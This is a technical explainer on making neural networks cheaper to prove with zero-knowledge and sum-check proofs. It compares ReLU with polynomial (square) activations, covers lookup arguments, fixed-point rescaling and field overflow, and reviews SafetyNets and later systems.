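# Neural networks designed to be cheap to prove: polynomial activations and low-bit weights

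## What makes a neural network expensive to prove?

A proof-friendly network is a neural network whose architecture or number format was chosen so that proving its outputs takes less computation. In the cryptographic sense used here, proving involves two parties. The prover runs the network and produces a short string of data, the proof. The verifier checks the proof and can then be confident that the stated output came from the stated network, without running the network again. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical arrangement, in which a client sends an input to a service provider and the provider returns a prediction with a proof. Both sides know the input and the prediction, but only the provider knows the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights are part of the witness, which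 consists of the prover's secret inputs and all its intermediate values. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the witness except that a valid one exists.

To stop the provider from swapping in other weights, the proof refers to a commitment, a short value that binds the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. The architecture, unlike the weights, usually becomes public. *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing schemes for image-recognition networks reveal the number and order of the layers. The proof establishes only that the committed network produced the answer, so a wrong answer can still have a valid proof.

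*ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) names three groups who might want such proofs: auditors of a closed recommendation system, people who log in with their face but don't want to upload it, and lenders who rely on a computed credit score. Each case needs something besides the proof, such as a camera that signs its pictures. In *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues), an AI company proves its training run to a government regulator.

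Proving a computation with a general-purpose proof system takes 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much work as running it, according to *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026). Verification is much faster than proving. Chen and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to prove one output of MobileNet, a small image classifier, and 18 milliseconds to verify it. Specialised provers have far less overhead than general-purpose ones. Benno and colleagues proved an output of the 125-million-parameter language model GPT-2 in about 38 seconds on a laptop. The overhead therefore depends heavily on how well the proof system suits the operations inside the network, and some of those operations suit it badly.

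### Numbers in a finite field

Most of these proof systems compute in a finite field, which here means the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some large prime p, often 254 bits long. They replace every sum and product with its remainder on division by p. Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, which a finite field cannot represent natively, as *ZKTorch* (2025) notes. Provers therefore use fixed-point numbers. They multiply each real number by a scale such as 2⁵, round to the nearest integer, and store a negative integer −a as p − a. All the numbers in a layer typically share one scale, as in *Certified but Private* (2026).

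*Bionetta* (2025), a technical report from the developers Rarimo and Distributed Lab, works through the example of multiplying 0.2 by −0.3 in the field with p = 9967, at scale 2⁵ = 32.

- 0.2 becomes 6, since 0.2 × 32 = 6.4.
- −0.3 becomes −10, which the field stores as 9957.
- Their product in the field is 9907, which stands for −60.

Both factors have a scale of 32, so their product has a scale of 1024. The result is −60/1024, or about −0.059, while the true answer is −0.06.

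Another multiplication would raise the scale to 2¹⁵, and after enough of them the number would exceed the field's range and wrap around to a wrong value. Rescaling prevents this by dividing by 32 and rounding, which turns −60 into −2, or −0.0625 at the original scale. An ordinary processor does this with a bit shift, which takes almost no time. Field arithmetic has no equivalent operation, so the prover has to supply a quotient q and a remainder r and show that −60 = 32q + r, here with q = −2 and r = 4.

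A dishonest prover could satisfy that equation with false values. In this field, q = 1244 and r = 0 also work, because 32 × 1244 = 39,808 leaves the remainder 9907, and 1244 would stand for 38.875. The proof must therefore also show that r lies between 0 and 31 and that q lies in its proper range. Cryptographers call this a range proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also uses range proofs to rule out overflow. Much of the work of proving a network goes into range proofs of one kind or another.

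### Counting the constraints of one neuron

The simplest way to measure the work of proving a computation is to count its constraints in R1CS, short for rank-1 constraint system. A constraint is an equation of the form A × B = C, where A, B and C are each linear combinations of the witness values and the public values. To prove y = x₁³ + x₂², for instance, *Bionetta* uses three constraints: t₁ = x₁ × x₁, then t₂ = t₁ × x₁, then y − t₂ = x₂ × x₂. The final addition needs no constraint of its own because it is part of a linear combination, and the same is true of any multiplication by a known constant. The prover still has to carry out these operations, but proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of constraints and secret values, as *ZENO* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains.

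For example, a neuron that reads all 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products, and applies ReLU. ReLU, the most common activation function in image networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In this example, the pixels and weights are both secret, and the field has 254 bits.

The products require 784 constraints, one for each pair of secret numbers. The sum adds no constraints, although Feng and colleagues count one more to check that it equals a stated result.

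ReLU then needs the sign of the sum. Field elements wrap around, so a few additions and multiplications can't test whether one is greater than zero. The standard method is bit decomposition. The prover supplies the number's 254 binary digits, and the proof checks that they add up to the number when weighted by powers of two. It also checks that each digit x satisfies x(1 − x) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1. The top digit gives the sign, and one more constraint multiplies the number by 0 or 1 accordingly. *Bionetta* puts the total at b + 1 constraints for a b-bit field, so ReLU takes 255 constraints here, compared with a single instruction on a processor.

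The digits are already in the witness, so the prover can rescale at this point without another range proof by leaving the lowest few out of the output. Rescaling anywhere else in the network would require one.

The prover can decompose fewer than 254 bits if the sum is known to be small enough. For example, if the sum never needs more than 24 bits, the prover can add 2²³ to make it non-negative and decompose only 24 bits. Chen and colleagues count this way, with b as the width of the fixed-point number rather than the field. This reduces the number of bits about tenfold, but it requires a bound that holds for every input the network might receive.

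A lookup argument is the main alternative to bits. The prover and verifier agree on a table, and a sub-proof shows that every value being checked appears in it. One efficient version, which *Bionetta* adopts, compares two sums of fractions. If the prover's values are 2, 2 and 3 and the table holds 0, 1, 2 and 3, then 1/(X+2) + 1/(X+2) + 1/(X+3) must equal 2/(X+2) + 1/(X+3), where the numerators on the right count how often each entry occurs. The proof tests the equality at one random X. A value outside the table would add a fraction on the left that nothing on the right can match, so the test would almost certainly fail.

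For ReLU, the table can hold input-output pairs directly. In the system of Chen and colleagues, each ReLU then takes two cells of the proof's grid, compared with b + 2 for bit decomposition, but the table has at least 2ᵇ rows. Which method is more efficient depends on the number of ReLUs. In their example with 16-bit numbers, bit decomposition is better for a single ReLU and the table is better for 262,144. For wide inputs, the direct table becomes intolerably large, according to *Scalable Zero-knowledge Proofs for Non-linear Functions in Machine Learning*, so systems first cut the number into pieces. *Bionetta* checks pieces of w bits against a table of the numbers below 2ʷ. This takes about b/w + 4 constraints per ReLU, plus 2ʷ⁺¹ once for the whole network.

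With 16-bit pieces, the neuron's account looks like this:

| Step | Secret weights, bits | Secret weights, lookup | Public weights, bits | Public weights, lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 products | 784 | 784 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU with rescaling | 255 | about 20 | 255 | about 20 |
| Total | 1,039 | about 804 | 255 | about 20 |

The lookup columns exclude each neuron's share of the lookup table, which is about 22 constraints in a network with 6,000 ReLUs. On a test network of about that size, with public weights, *Bionetta* cut the number of constraints from 1.57 million to 0.25 million by switching from bits to lookups, and proving time fell from 8.3 seconds to 3 seconds.

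ReLU is easier to prove because the input's sign bit determines whether the output is the input or zero. Functions such as tanh, or the exponential in softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities), have no such shortcut and generally need lookup tables that cover their whole input range.

### Secret weights and public weights

The zeros in the table come from treating the weights as constants. If the weights are public, w₁x₁ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ is a linear combination of the secret pixels and needs no constraint of its own. *Bionetta* bases its whole design on this and writes the weights into the circuit, so retraining the network requires a new setup.

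Keeping the weights secret adds many more constraints for some real architectures than for others. With lookups in both cases, *Bionetta* counts 1.16 million constraints for the image classifier ResNet18 if the weights are public and 37.85 million if they are secret. For MobileNetV2, the counts are 2.78 million and 7.97 million. ResNet18 needs fewer constraints than MobileNetV2 with public weights but far more with secret weights, because it does many more multiplications for each activation. Proving ResNet18 takes 14 seconds with public weights and, as estimated from the constraint count, 270 seconds with secret weights.

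Public weights work for someone proving something about their own face with a published model, but not for a company under audit that wants to keep its model secret. Making the inputs public instead, as an auditor with a public test set might, avoids extra proving work for the products only in the first layer, because every later activation depends on the secret weights and is therefore secret too.

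### Sum-check and commitments

Keeping the weights secret seems to require a prohibitive amount of proving work in R1CS, but the amount depends on the proof system. Other systems use the fact that checking a matrix product takes less work than computing one. For example, Chen and colleagues use an old test for B = WA that multiplies both sides by a random vector, so the proof handles a few matrix-vector products instead of the full matrix product.

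Sum-check takes the idea further. Sun and colleagues treat each matrix as a polynomial whose variables are the binary digits of the row and column numbers. The polynomial gives the matrix's entries when the variables are zeros and ones, but it can be evaluated at any other point of the field too. The verifier picks a random point, which reduces the claim that Z = XY to a claim that one value of Z's polynomial equals a sum, over the inner index j, of values of X's polynomial times values of Y's. The two parties then eliminate j one binary digit at a time. In each round the prover sends a small polynomial, the verifier replies with a random number, and the number of terms in the sum halves. A sum of 1,024 terms takes ten rounds to reduce to a single value of each polynomial, and the prover then shows that these values agree with the commitments to X and Y. The individual products don't need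 constraints. Benno and colleagues quote an estimate that a sum-check built for matrix multiplication can leave the prover a fraction of a percent slower than an unverified multiplication.

According to Thaler's *Sum-check Is All You Need* (2025), such a prover spends most of its work committing to data and proving that the committed data are well-formed. ReLU adds to both tasks. In a chain of additions and multiplications, a claim about one layer's output can be reduced to a claim about its input, so the prover does not need to commit to the values in between. This works for squaring but not for ReLU. In the system of Sun and colleagues, the prover must commit to the inputs and outputs of each ReLU layer, supply the sign and absolute value of every entry, and prove that all of these are consistent. So with sum-check, the linear layers take fairly little work to prove even when the weights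 are secret, and the nonlinear layers again stand out as the more demanding ones.

### What a designer can change

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that, across many systems, the parts that take the most work to prove are nonlinear functions and the number formats used to represent real-valued arithmetic in a finite field. Someone who can change the network, and not just the prover, can reduce this work in three ways.

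The activation function is one factor in how many constraints a proof needs. Squaring a number takes one constraint, compared with 255 for ReLU using bit decomposition or about 20 using a lookup. However, the square comes out at double the scale, and squaring doesn't provide the rescaling that ReLU's digit decomposition gives without extra constraints.

The number format of the weights also affects how much computation a proof takes. One- or two-bit weights produce smaller sums than 16-bit weights, so proving a sum's sign or its rescaling requires fewer digits or a smaller lookup table.

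The last factor is how often the network calls a nonlinear function, and over what range of inputs. Halving the number of calls halves the work of proving them. A narrower range allows a smaller lookup table. Benno and colleagues divide the inputs of tanh and similar functions by 4, which keeps the table to 65,536 entries but changes the function the network computes. They report output differences of up to 55 units at a scale of 128, or about 0.43, and judge that acceptable for most tasks.

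## How does squaring in place of ReLU simplify the proof?

A network whose only activation is x² consists entirely of additions and multiplications, which a finite field supports directly. Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017), in *SafetyNets*, used this fact to build what was, to their knowledge, the first protocol for verifying the execution of a deep neural network. CryptoNets, a system for running networks on encrypted data, had used the same activation a year earlier. In SafetyNets, the prover is a cloud server and the verifier is a client who sends it a batch of inputs. Both know the weights. The client only wants to check the answers with less work than running the network, so the protocol hides nothing and needs no commitments.

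### From a layer's outputs to its inputs

A layer with square activations computes y = (Wx + b)², where W is the weight matrix, b is the bias vector, and the square applies to each entry separately. The protocol splits this into two steps, z = Wx + b and y = z². For a batch of inputs, x, y and z are tables with one row per neuron and one column per input.

As in the previous section, sum-check treats each table as a polynomial in the binary digits of its row and column numbers. The polynomial for y, called its extension and written Ỹ, has degree one in each digit. Suppose the prover has claimed a value of Ỹ at a random point. The verifier must turn this into a claim about Z̃, the extension of z.

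Squaring Z̃ does not give Ỹ. For example, a layer of two neurons with a single input might have z = (3, 5) and therefore y = (9, 25). If the digit t numbers the neurons 0 and 1, then Z̃(t) = 3 + 2t and Ỹ(t) = 9 + 16t. At t = 2, Ỹ is 41, but the square of Z̃ is 49. Squaring raises the degree to two, so Z̃² and the linear Ỹ agree only at t = 0 and t = 1.

The protocol instead writes Ỹ as a weighted sum of squares:

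Ỹ(s) = Σⱼ I(s, j) · Z̃(j)²

Here j runs over the strings of zeros and ones that number the table's entries. When s is also such a string, the polynomial I(s, j) equals 1 if s and j are the same and 0 otherwise. For a single digit, I(s, j) = sj + (1 − s)(1 − j), and for longer strings it is the product of one such factor per digit. Both sides of the identity have degree at most one in each digit of s, and they agree whenever every digit is 0 or 1, so they are the same polynomial. Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, uses this argument for any polynomial that matches a layer's values at zeros and ones. In the example, I(2, 0) = −1 and I(2, 1) = 2, which gives −9 + 50 = 41.

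The right-hand side is a sum over all zero-one values of the digits of j, so sum-check applies to it. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial in one of those digits. I has degree one in that digit and Z̃² has degree two, so their product is a cubic.

The example has one digit and therefore one round:

- The prover sends g(t) = (3t − 1)(3 + 2t)² = 12t³ + 32t² + 15t − 9.
- The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = −9 + 50 = 41, picks a random number, say 3, and computes g(3) = 648.
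- The prover states that Z̃(3) = 9, and the verifier checks that 8 × 9² = 648.

What remains is the claim that Z̃(3) = 9, which is about the activation's inputs.

The prover and verifier then run a separate sum-check for the matrix product, as in the previous section, with quadratic messages. Biases add one more small sum-check. This leaves a claim about one value of W̃, which the verifier computes from the weights, and a claim about one value of X̃, the extension of the output of the layer below. The protocol repeats for each layer down to the network's inputs, which the verifier also knows. The prover never supplies signs, binary digits or table entries.

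Squaring also simplifies the proof because it takes only one input. If a layer multiplied pairs of different neurons, sum-check would generally end with two claims about the layer below, and Thaler's protocol needs an extra step to merge them into one.

### The chance of accepting a wrong answer

Suppose the prover reports 26 instead of 25 in the example. The claim at t = 2 becomes 43, so the prover must send a different cubic from the true g, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 41. Two different cubics agree at no more than three points, so the chance that the verifier's random number is one of these, and the prover gets through this round without another false claim, is at most 3/p. Otherwise the prover must give a false value of Z̃, and the false claims continue down the network until they reach weights or inputs that the verifier can check.

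Ghodsi and colleagues add up these chances over the whole network to bound the soundness error, the probability that a wrong result passes. The bound is 3B · Σnᵢ/p, where B is the number of inputs in the batch and nᵢ is the number of neurons in layer i, counting the input values as layer 0. Their speech-recognition network has 8,028 input values and neurons in total. With a batch of 2,048 and p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the bound is about 1 in 47 billion, and it holds however much computing power the prover has.

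The true risk is much lower than the formula of Ghodsi and colleagues implies. Katz's general bound for sum-check, in *ZK Proofs*, puts the error at no more than the sum of the variables' degrees divided by the field size, p. An activation layer with 2,000 neurons and that batch size has 22 variables of degree three, so it adds at most 66/p to the error. The formula of Ghodsi and colleagues gives about 12 million/p for the same layer.

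### Activations of higher degree

For a polynomial activation σ of degree d, σ(Z̃) replaces Z̃² inside the sum, and the rest of the identity stays the same. Each message then has degree d + 1, and the number of rounds does not change.

| Step | Degree of message | Numbers per message | Bound on error per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix product | 2 | 3 | 2/p |
| x², or x² + x | 3 | 4 | 3/p |
| Activation of degree 4 | 5 | 6 | 5/p |
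| Activation of degree d | d + 1 | d + 2 | (d + 1)/p |

The prover's work per round also grows roughly in proportion to d + 2, since the prover has to evaluate the sum at that many points. Lower-degree terms don't lengthen the messages, so x² + x needs no more communication than x².

A designer can also build a high power from a chain of squares. For x¹⁶, the prover sends 16 numbers per digit with four squaring steps and 18 with a single step. For x⁴ and x⁸, it sends fewer with a single step. Thaler uses a similar chain to test whether a number is zero, because raising a number to the power p − 1 gives 0 if it is zero and 1 otherwise. When the prime p has the form 2ᵏ − 1, this takes k + 1 layers of multiplications.

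Every function on a finite field is a polynomial, including ReLU, but ReLU's degree is very high. ReLU is zero at 0 and at every negative number, a total of (p + 1)/2 elements, and a non-zero polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the degree is therefore at least 2⁶⁰, and one message would contain more than 2⁶⁰ numbers.

### Restrictions on the network

The protocol of Ghodsi and colleagues requires every activation before the output layer to be a polynomial with integer coefficients. It also rules out max pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small patch. Their networks instead use sum pooling, which adds up the values in the patch. Sum pooling is linear, so it can become part of the next layer's weight matrix.

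The softmax at the end of the network isn't a polynomial either, so the prover sends its inputs and the verifier computes the softmax. This adds no communication, because softmax has as many inputs as outputs.

The other restrictions come from the proof's setting. The verifier must hold all the weights, which rules out secret models. One wrong answer makes the verifier reject the whole batch. The protocol doesn't rescale values, so every value in the network must stay between −(p − 1)/2 and (p − 1)/2. This limits how precisely the weights and inputs can approximate the originals.

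### Accuracy and run times

Ghodsi and colleagues tested three tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), the same digits on random backgrounds (MNIST-Back-Rand), and speech recognition (TIMIT). They used a network with two convolutional layers for the digits and one with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons each for speech. They also trained a ReLU version of each network as a baseline.

The square networks were competitive with the ReLU networks on all three tasks, and their error appeared to fall faster during training. Training them required gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, because the slope of x² grows with x. After conversion to integers, the test errors were 0.63% on MNIST, 4.67% on MNIST-Back-Rand and 25.7% on TIMIT. For TIMIT, the paper's abstract instead gives an accuracy of 75.22%, an error of 24.78%.

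The abstract is also generous in calling these results state of the art. Ghodsi and colleagues cite lower errors of 0.45% on MNIST, for a network with an activation that their protocol can't handle, and 18.5% on TIMIT, for a group of nine networks. They suggest that the protocol could verify such a group one network at a time.

In tests of the speech network on a laptop processor, with batches of 256 to 2,048 inputs, proving added about 5% to the server's running time. Verification was 8 to 82 times faster than running the network, and the server and the verifier exchanged less than 8 kilobytes for the largest batch.

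These figures depend on large batches. Multiplying a 2,000 × 2,000 weight matrix by a batch of 2,048 inputs takes about 8.2 billion multiplications. The prover's extra work grows only with the sizes of the tables, which have about 8 million entries in total, and the verifier goes through the 4 million weights once for the whole batch. Georgetown University's *Lecture 5* gives timings for the matrix protocol alone that show the same pattern. For two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, computing the product took 18.23 seconds, proving it took another 0.13 seconds, and verifying it took 0.30 seconds.

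The 5% is relative to running the network in field arithmetic. It excludes the overhead of switching to field arithmetic for a company that normally runs its model in floating point, perhaps on a graphics processor.

### The objection that the class is narrow

In their published reviews, the three NIPS (now NeurIPS) reviewers of *SafetyNets* (2017) all mention how much the protocol restricts the network. One calls the restrictions severe but finds that they did little harm in the experiments, and asks whether the same would be true of harder image sets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Another hopes that later work will overcome the restrictions. The third judges the paper to be below the conference's standard, partly because it covers a "rather restricted class" of networks and partly because it applies known techniques quite directly.

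The protocol proves that the server computed individual outputs honestly. The third reviewer's main objection, that a buyer could test the finished network on a few labelled examples instead, mistakes this for a proof that someone trained the network correctly. Such a test would measure the network's average accuracy, but it wouldn't show whether the server had computed those individual outputs honestly.

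In *On Polynomial Approximations for Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable ReLU Networks*, Ali, So and Avestimehr (2020) trained a network with seven activation layers on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of everyday objects. Accuracy was 84.6% with ReLU and 77.4% with squaring. In a second network, with nine activation layers, squaring reached 81.0%. So the competitive results that Ghodsi and colleagues found on digits and speech didn't carry over to these deeper networks and harder images.

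Ali and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by using x² + x, which equals twice the ReLU at −1, 0 and 1. Accuracy rose to 83.0% in the first network and 88.7% in the second, without lengthening the sum-check messages. Since x² + x = (x + ½)² − ¼, a network using x² could in principle produce nearly the same function by adjusting its biases. The gap between the two activations therefore probably comes more from training than from what the networks can represent.

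### Which later systems kept the square

Several later systems returned to ReLU. Chabanne, Keuffer and Molva, in *Embedded Proofs for Verifiable Neural Networks*, object that square activations make training unstable and that cloud providers are unlikely to share their weights. They use sum-check only for the matrix products and handle ReLU with Pinocchio, a general-purpose proof system. Pinocchio also proves that the sum-check verifier would have accepted, which lets the prover keep its weights private. Sun and colleagues use exact ReLU in proofs of training because polynomial substitutes depart from standard architectures, although this requires the extra commitments described in the previous section. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *pvCNN*, replace activations with a degree-two polynomial only in the part of the network that runs on encrypted data.

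In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept quadratic activations (az² + bz) in language models of about 32 million and 124 million parameters. Their verifier checks commitments to the weights, so it doesn't need the weights. The factors that normalise the values within each layer aren't polynomial, and the proof takes them as given.

In a benchmark on synthetic numbers, sum-check covers the activations much as it does in the protocol of Ghodsi and colleagues. For the trained models, Liang and colleagues round after each multiplication. The prover publishes all the intermediate values, a separate worker checks the squares and the rounding directly, and sum-check covers only the matrix products. Proving one of the smaller model's eight blocks on an input of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) took about 41 seconds. Verification took 0.21 seconds,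 2.29 times as long as running the block. The short input probably explains part of the difference from the earlier results, since the block uses each weight only a few times when it runs on eight tokens.

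## Does the growth of numbers cancel the saving?

The protocol of Ghodsi and colleagues never rescales, so every multiplication makes the numbers longer. Multiplying by a weight adds a fixed number of bits to the scale. Squaring doubles the number of bits accumulated so far, so the values no longer fit in the field if the network is too deep.

### How fast the scale grows

Suppose the inputs have scale α and the weights have scale β. The first layer multiplies inputs by weights, which gives a scale of αβ, and squaring turns this into α²β². The second layer multiplies by weights again, for α²β³, and its squares have scale α⁴β⁶. Each further layer adds one factor of β and then doubles both exponents. After L layers, the scale is

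α^(2^L) · β^(2^(L+1) − 2)

With α = β = 16, each factor takes four bits:

| Square layers | Scale | Bits | Fits a 61-bit field | Fits a 254-bit field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α²β² | 16 | yes | yes |
| 2 | α⁴β⁶ | 40 | yes | yes |
| 3 | α⁸β¹⁴ | 88 | no | yes |
| 4 | α¹⁶β³⁰ | 184 | no | yes |
| 5 | α³²β⁶² | 376 | no | no |

The values require bits beyond those used for the scale. A value of 50, for example, takes six more bits, and its sign takes another.

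Doubling the width of the field allows only about one more layer. Lowering the scale doesn't help much either, since seven square layers would need 382 bits even at a scale of 2, which rounds every weight to the nearest half.

ReLU doesn't change the scale, so without rescaling, the scale in a ReLU network would grow only to αβ^L after L layers. At a scale of 16, a 254-bit field would have room for about 60 layers. *Bionetta* describes a similar limit in keras2circom, a tool that translates networks into circuits. With L layers, the scale of each weight can't exceed 10^(76/L), which is about 340 for 30 layers.

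Higher-degree polynomials reach the field's size limit in fewer layers. With an activation of degree 4 and the same scales, the numbers reach 32 bits after one layer, 144 after two and 592 after three. At high precision, even a single activation can overflow. In an example from *Bionetta*, the prover computes x⁵ in a 254-bit field with 80 bits of precision. Without rescaling, the result would have a scale of 400 bits, so the prover rescales x³ before multiplying it by x², and then rescales the product.

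Numbers must also have the same scale before the prover can add them. For x² + x, the prover multiplies x by a constant to give it the same scale as x², which adds no constraints. A bias in layer i needs the scale α^(2^(i−1)) · β^(2^i − 1). Ghodsi and colleagues print β^(2^(i−1) + 1) for the second factor, but the two exponents of β are equal only in the second layer, so theirs is probably a mistake.

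### Checking the formula against SafetyNets

Ghodsi and colleagues recorded the largest value inside their network for digits on random backgrounds, using 25 combinations of scales from 4 to 64. This network has two square layers and then a linear one, which adds a factor of β, so the formula predicts a scale of α⁴β⁷. When both scales are equal, the measurements fit well:

| α = β | α⁴β⁷ | Largest value | Largest value ÷ scale | Validation error |
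|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.2 × 10⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁸ | 95 | 18.8% |
| 8 | 8.6 × 10⁹ | 6.9 × 10¹¹ | 80 | 7.2% |
| 16 | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 74 | 3.6% |
| 32 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 72 | 3.7% |
| 64 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 76 | 3.6% |

The fourth column gives the largest value before scaling. That value stays between 72 and 95 while the integers grow by 13 orders of magnitude.

The measurements with unequal scales fit the formula only if the published table swaps α and β. Doubling the scale labelled α multiplies the largest value by 100 to 138, close to the 2⁷ = 128 that the formula predicts for the weight scale. Doubling the scale labelled β multiplies it by 15 to 17, close to the 2⁴ = 16 predicted for the input scale.

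If the labels are swapped, accuracy depends almost entirely on the scale of the weights. A weight scale of 4 gives an error of about 19% whatever the input scale, and a weight scale of 16 or more gives about 4%. It is therefore better to save bits on the inputs than on the weights. Reducing the input scale from 16 to 4 shortens the largest value by about eight bits and raises the validation error from 3.6% to 4.2%.

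In the field with p = 2⁶¹ − 1, values can't exceed (p − 1)/2, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. (The paper's text gives 1.35 × 10¹⁸, but its table marks a maximum of 1.3 × 10¹⁸ as too large.) Ghodsi and colleagues chose 16 for both scales, which keeps values well below the limit. For plain digits and speech, they switched to p = 2¹²⁷ − 1. The speech network has three square layers and a linear one, so at a scale of 16, the scale alone would need 92 bits.

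The scales were chosen by checking validation data for overflow, but an unusual input could still push a value out of range. The value would then wrap around, and the proof would be valid for the wrapped-around result, because the verifier only checks arithmetic in the field.

### The case for keeping ReLU

A deeper network has to rescale its numbers, which requires the same kind of range proof that gives ReLU so many constraints. *Bionetta* rejects polynomial activations for this reason. In a b-bit field, computing a ReLU by bit decomposition takes b + 1 constraints, which already include the rescaling. Squaring takes one constraint, but rescaling the result requires a separate decomposition with about b constraints.

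The technical report puts this rescaling at "roughly d constraints", where d is the degree of the polynomial. That must be a misprint, because with d = 2 a square and its rescaling would take about three constraints, and the argument would favour squaring.

With b = 254, the comparison comes out like this:

- **Rescaling after every layer:** ReLU takes 255 constraints per activation. A square takes 1 + 254 = 255, so it saves nothing.
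- **Rescaling after every second layer:** ReLU still needs the sign in both layers, so a pair of activations takes 510 constraints. A pair of squares takes 1 + 1 + 254 = 256, or about half as many.

So the saving depends on how many layers the network can go without rescaling.

These totals assume the prover decomposes all 254 digits. A tighter bound on the values favours ReLU. For example, suppose inputs and weights have 15 bits of precision and the sums in each layer stay between −64 and 64. The input to a ReLU then has 30 bits for the fractional part, six for the whole-number part and one for the sign, so the ReLU takes 38 constraints.

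In a square network, the best time to rescale each sum is just before squaring it. By then the scale has grown to 45 bits, 30 from the previous square and 15 from the weights. Decomposition and squaring together take 53 constraints, or 106 per pair of activations. Rescaling only every second layer means decomposing a 112-bit number, which brings the total to 114 constraints per pair, compared with 76 for two ReLUs. With tight bounds, rescaling less often no longer helps, because the prover must decompose every bit that has built up.

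### The same comparison with lookups

Lookup arguments change the amounts more than the pattern. With 16-bit pieces, a ReLU or a rescaling takes about 20 constraints, and the whole network shares a table that adds 131,072. The test network in *Bionetta* has about 6,000 activations. If its layers were equally wide and its weights public, the totals would be roughly as follows:

| Activation | Bit decomposition | Lookups |
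|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with rescaling | 1,530,000 | 250,000 |
| Square, rescaling every layer | 1,530,000 | 256,000 |
| Square, rescaling every second layer | 768,000 | 197,000 |
| Square, no rescaling | 6,000 | 6,000 |

The ReLU figures are close to the counts that *Bionetta* reports for the compiled circuits.

Switching ReLU from bits to lookups removes about 1.28 million constraints and leaves the network unchanged. Replacing ReLU with squares and rescaling every second layer removes another 53,000, about a fifth of what remains. The shared table accounts for over half of the lookup total, which makes the benefit look smaller than it could be. By the formula in *Bionetta*, 13-bit pieces would suit a network of this size better, reducing the totals to about 158,000 for ReLU and 93,000 for squares with rescaling every second layer.

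With ReLU, rescaling needs no extra work only in designs that split the number into digits to find its sign. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two general-purpose frameworks, ezkl and zkml, that rescale and apply the activation in separate steps. To rescale, ezkl splits a number into base-16,384 digits and checks the range of each digit. It then looks up the activation in another table. zkml rescales with a division step and checks the range of the input to each activation lookup.

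In these frameworks, using a square as the activation would remove the activation lookup and, in zkml, the accompanying range check, but the rescaling would remain. Squaring also makes the number to rescale longer. In the 15-bit example, it has 52 bits instead of 37, so it takes four base-16,384 digits instead of three, and the extra digit offsets part of the saving.

Some of the range checks in these frameworks are unnecessary, whatever the network. Each operation includes every check it might need in isolation, even when a neighbouring operation already guarantees the same thing. For instance, a proof may check that a ReLU's output lies in one range, then check that the same number lies in a narrower range for the next layer. Xue and colleagues built a tool that finds and removes such unnecessary checks. It eliminated 25.5% of constraints on average and up to 48.7%, and cut proving time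 by 33.4% on average.

The tool has to consider the checks together. Suppose a circuit requires that x + y = 10 and that both x and y lie between 0 and 10. Each range check follows from the equation and the other check, so either one can be removed. But removing both would let a dishonest prover use x = −5 and y = 15.

Rescaling causes a similar problem with sum-check. The prover doesn't have to commit to anything for squaring, but for rescaling it must commit to a quotient and a remainder for every value. Ghodsi and colleagues measured their low overhead on a network that does not rescale.

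### Where squaring still saves work

Squaring saves the most in a network shallow enough that it never needs to rescale. At a scale of 16, such a network can have up to two square layers in a 61-bit field, three in a 127-bit field and four in a 254-bit field. Each activation then takes one constraint, and the circuit needs no lookup table. A larger field allows a deeper network but also slows every addition and multiplication, as Ghodsi and colleagues point out.

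A deeper network can still benefit if it rescales only occasionally, but its inputs and weights must then be less precise. In a 254-bit field, rescaling after every square layer allows at most 63 bits of precision in the inputs and weights. This limit falls to 25 bits when rescaling every second layer, 11 bits every third layer and 5 bits every fourth layer. The size of the values themselves reduces these limits a little further.

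*Bionetta* compares the outputs of its circuits with those of the original ReLU networks. Across five networks, the largest relative error was 0.52% with 15 bits of precision and 0.0037% with 30. By that measure, rescaling every second layer is probably precise enough for many uses. Rescaling only every third layer would leave fewer bits than *Bionetta* tested. Square networks may need more precision than these figures suggest, because squaring a number roughly doubles its relative error, and the effect compounds from layer to layer.

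The saving also depends on how much of the proof is due to activation functions. In R1CS with secret weights, most constraints come from multiplying weights by activations. The counts in *Bionetta* imply that, for ResNet18 with lookups, the proof would shrink by only about 3% even if activation functions added nothing to it.

### Is there a lower limit on the cost of ReLU?

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) claims to have proved a lower limit on the work needed to prove a ReLU. According to the thesis, a proof of n ReLUs in a field of size p must have length at least on the order of n log p. Guo concludes that proving a ReLU takes at least 128 times as much work as proving a linear operation at a standard security level. If this is right, existing systems, at about 147 times, are already close to the limit, and designers can only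 reduce the total further by changing the network to use fewer nonlinear operations.

The claim is about interactive oracle proofs, a model that covers many practical systems. In this model, the prover sends long messages, and the verifier replies with random challenges and reads only a few positions in each message. The bound applies to the total length of the messages, which is usually much larger than the finished proof. It assumes that the prover runs in polynomial time, as any practical prover does. Guo states that the bound covers systems based on lookups as well as sum-check.

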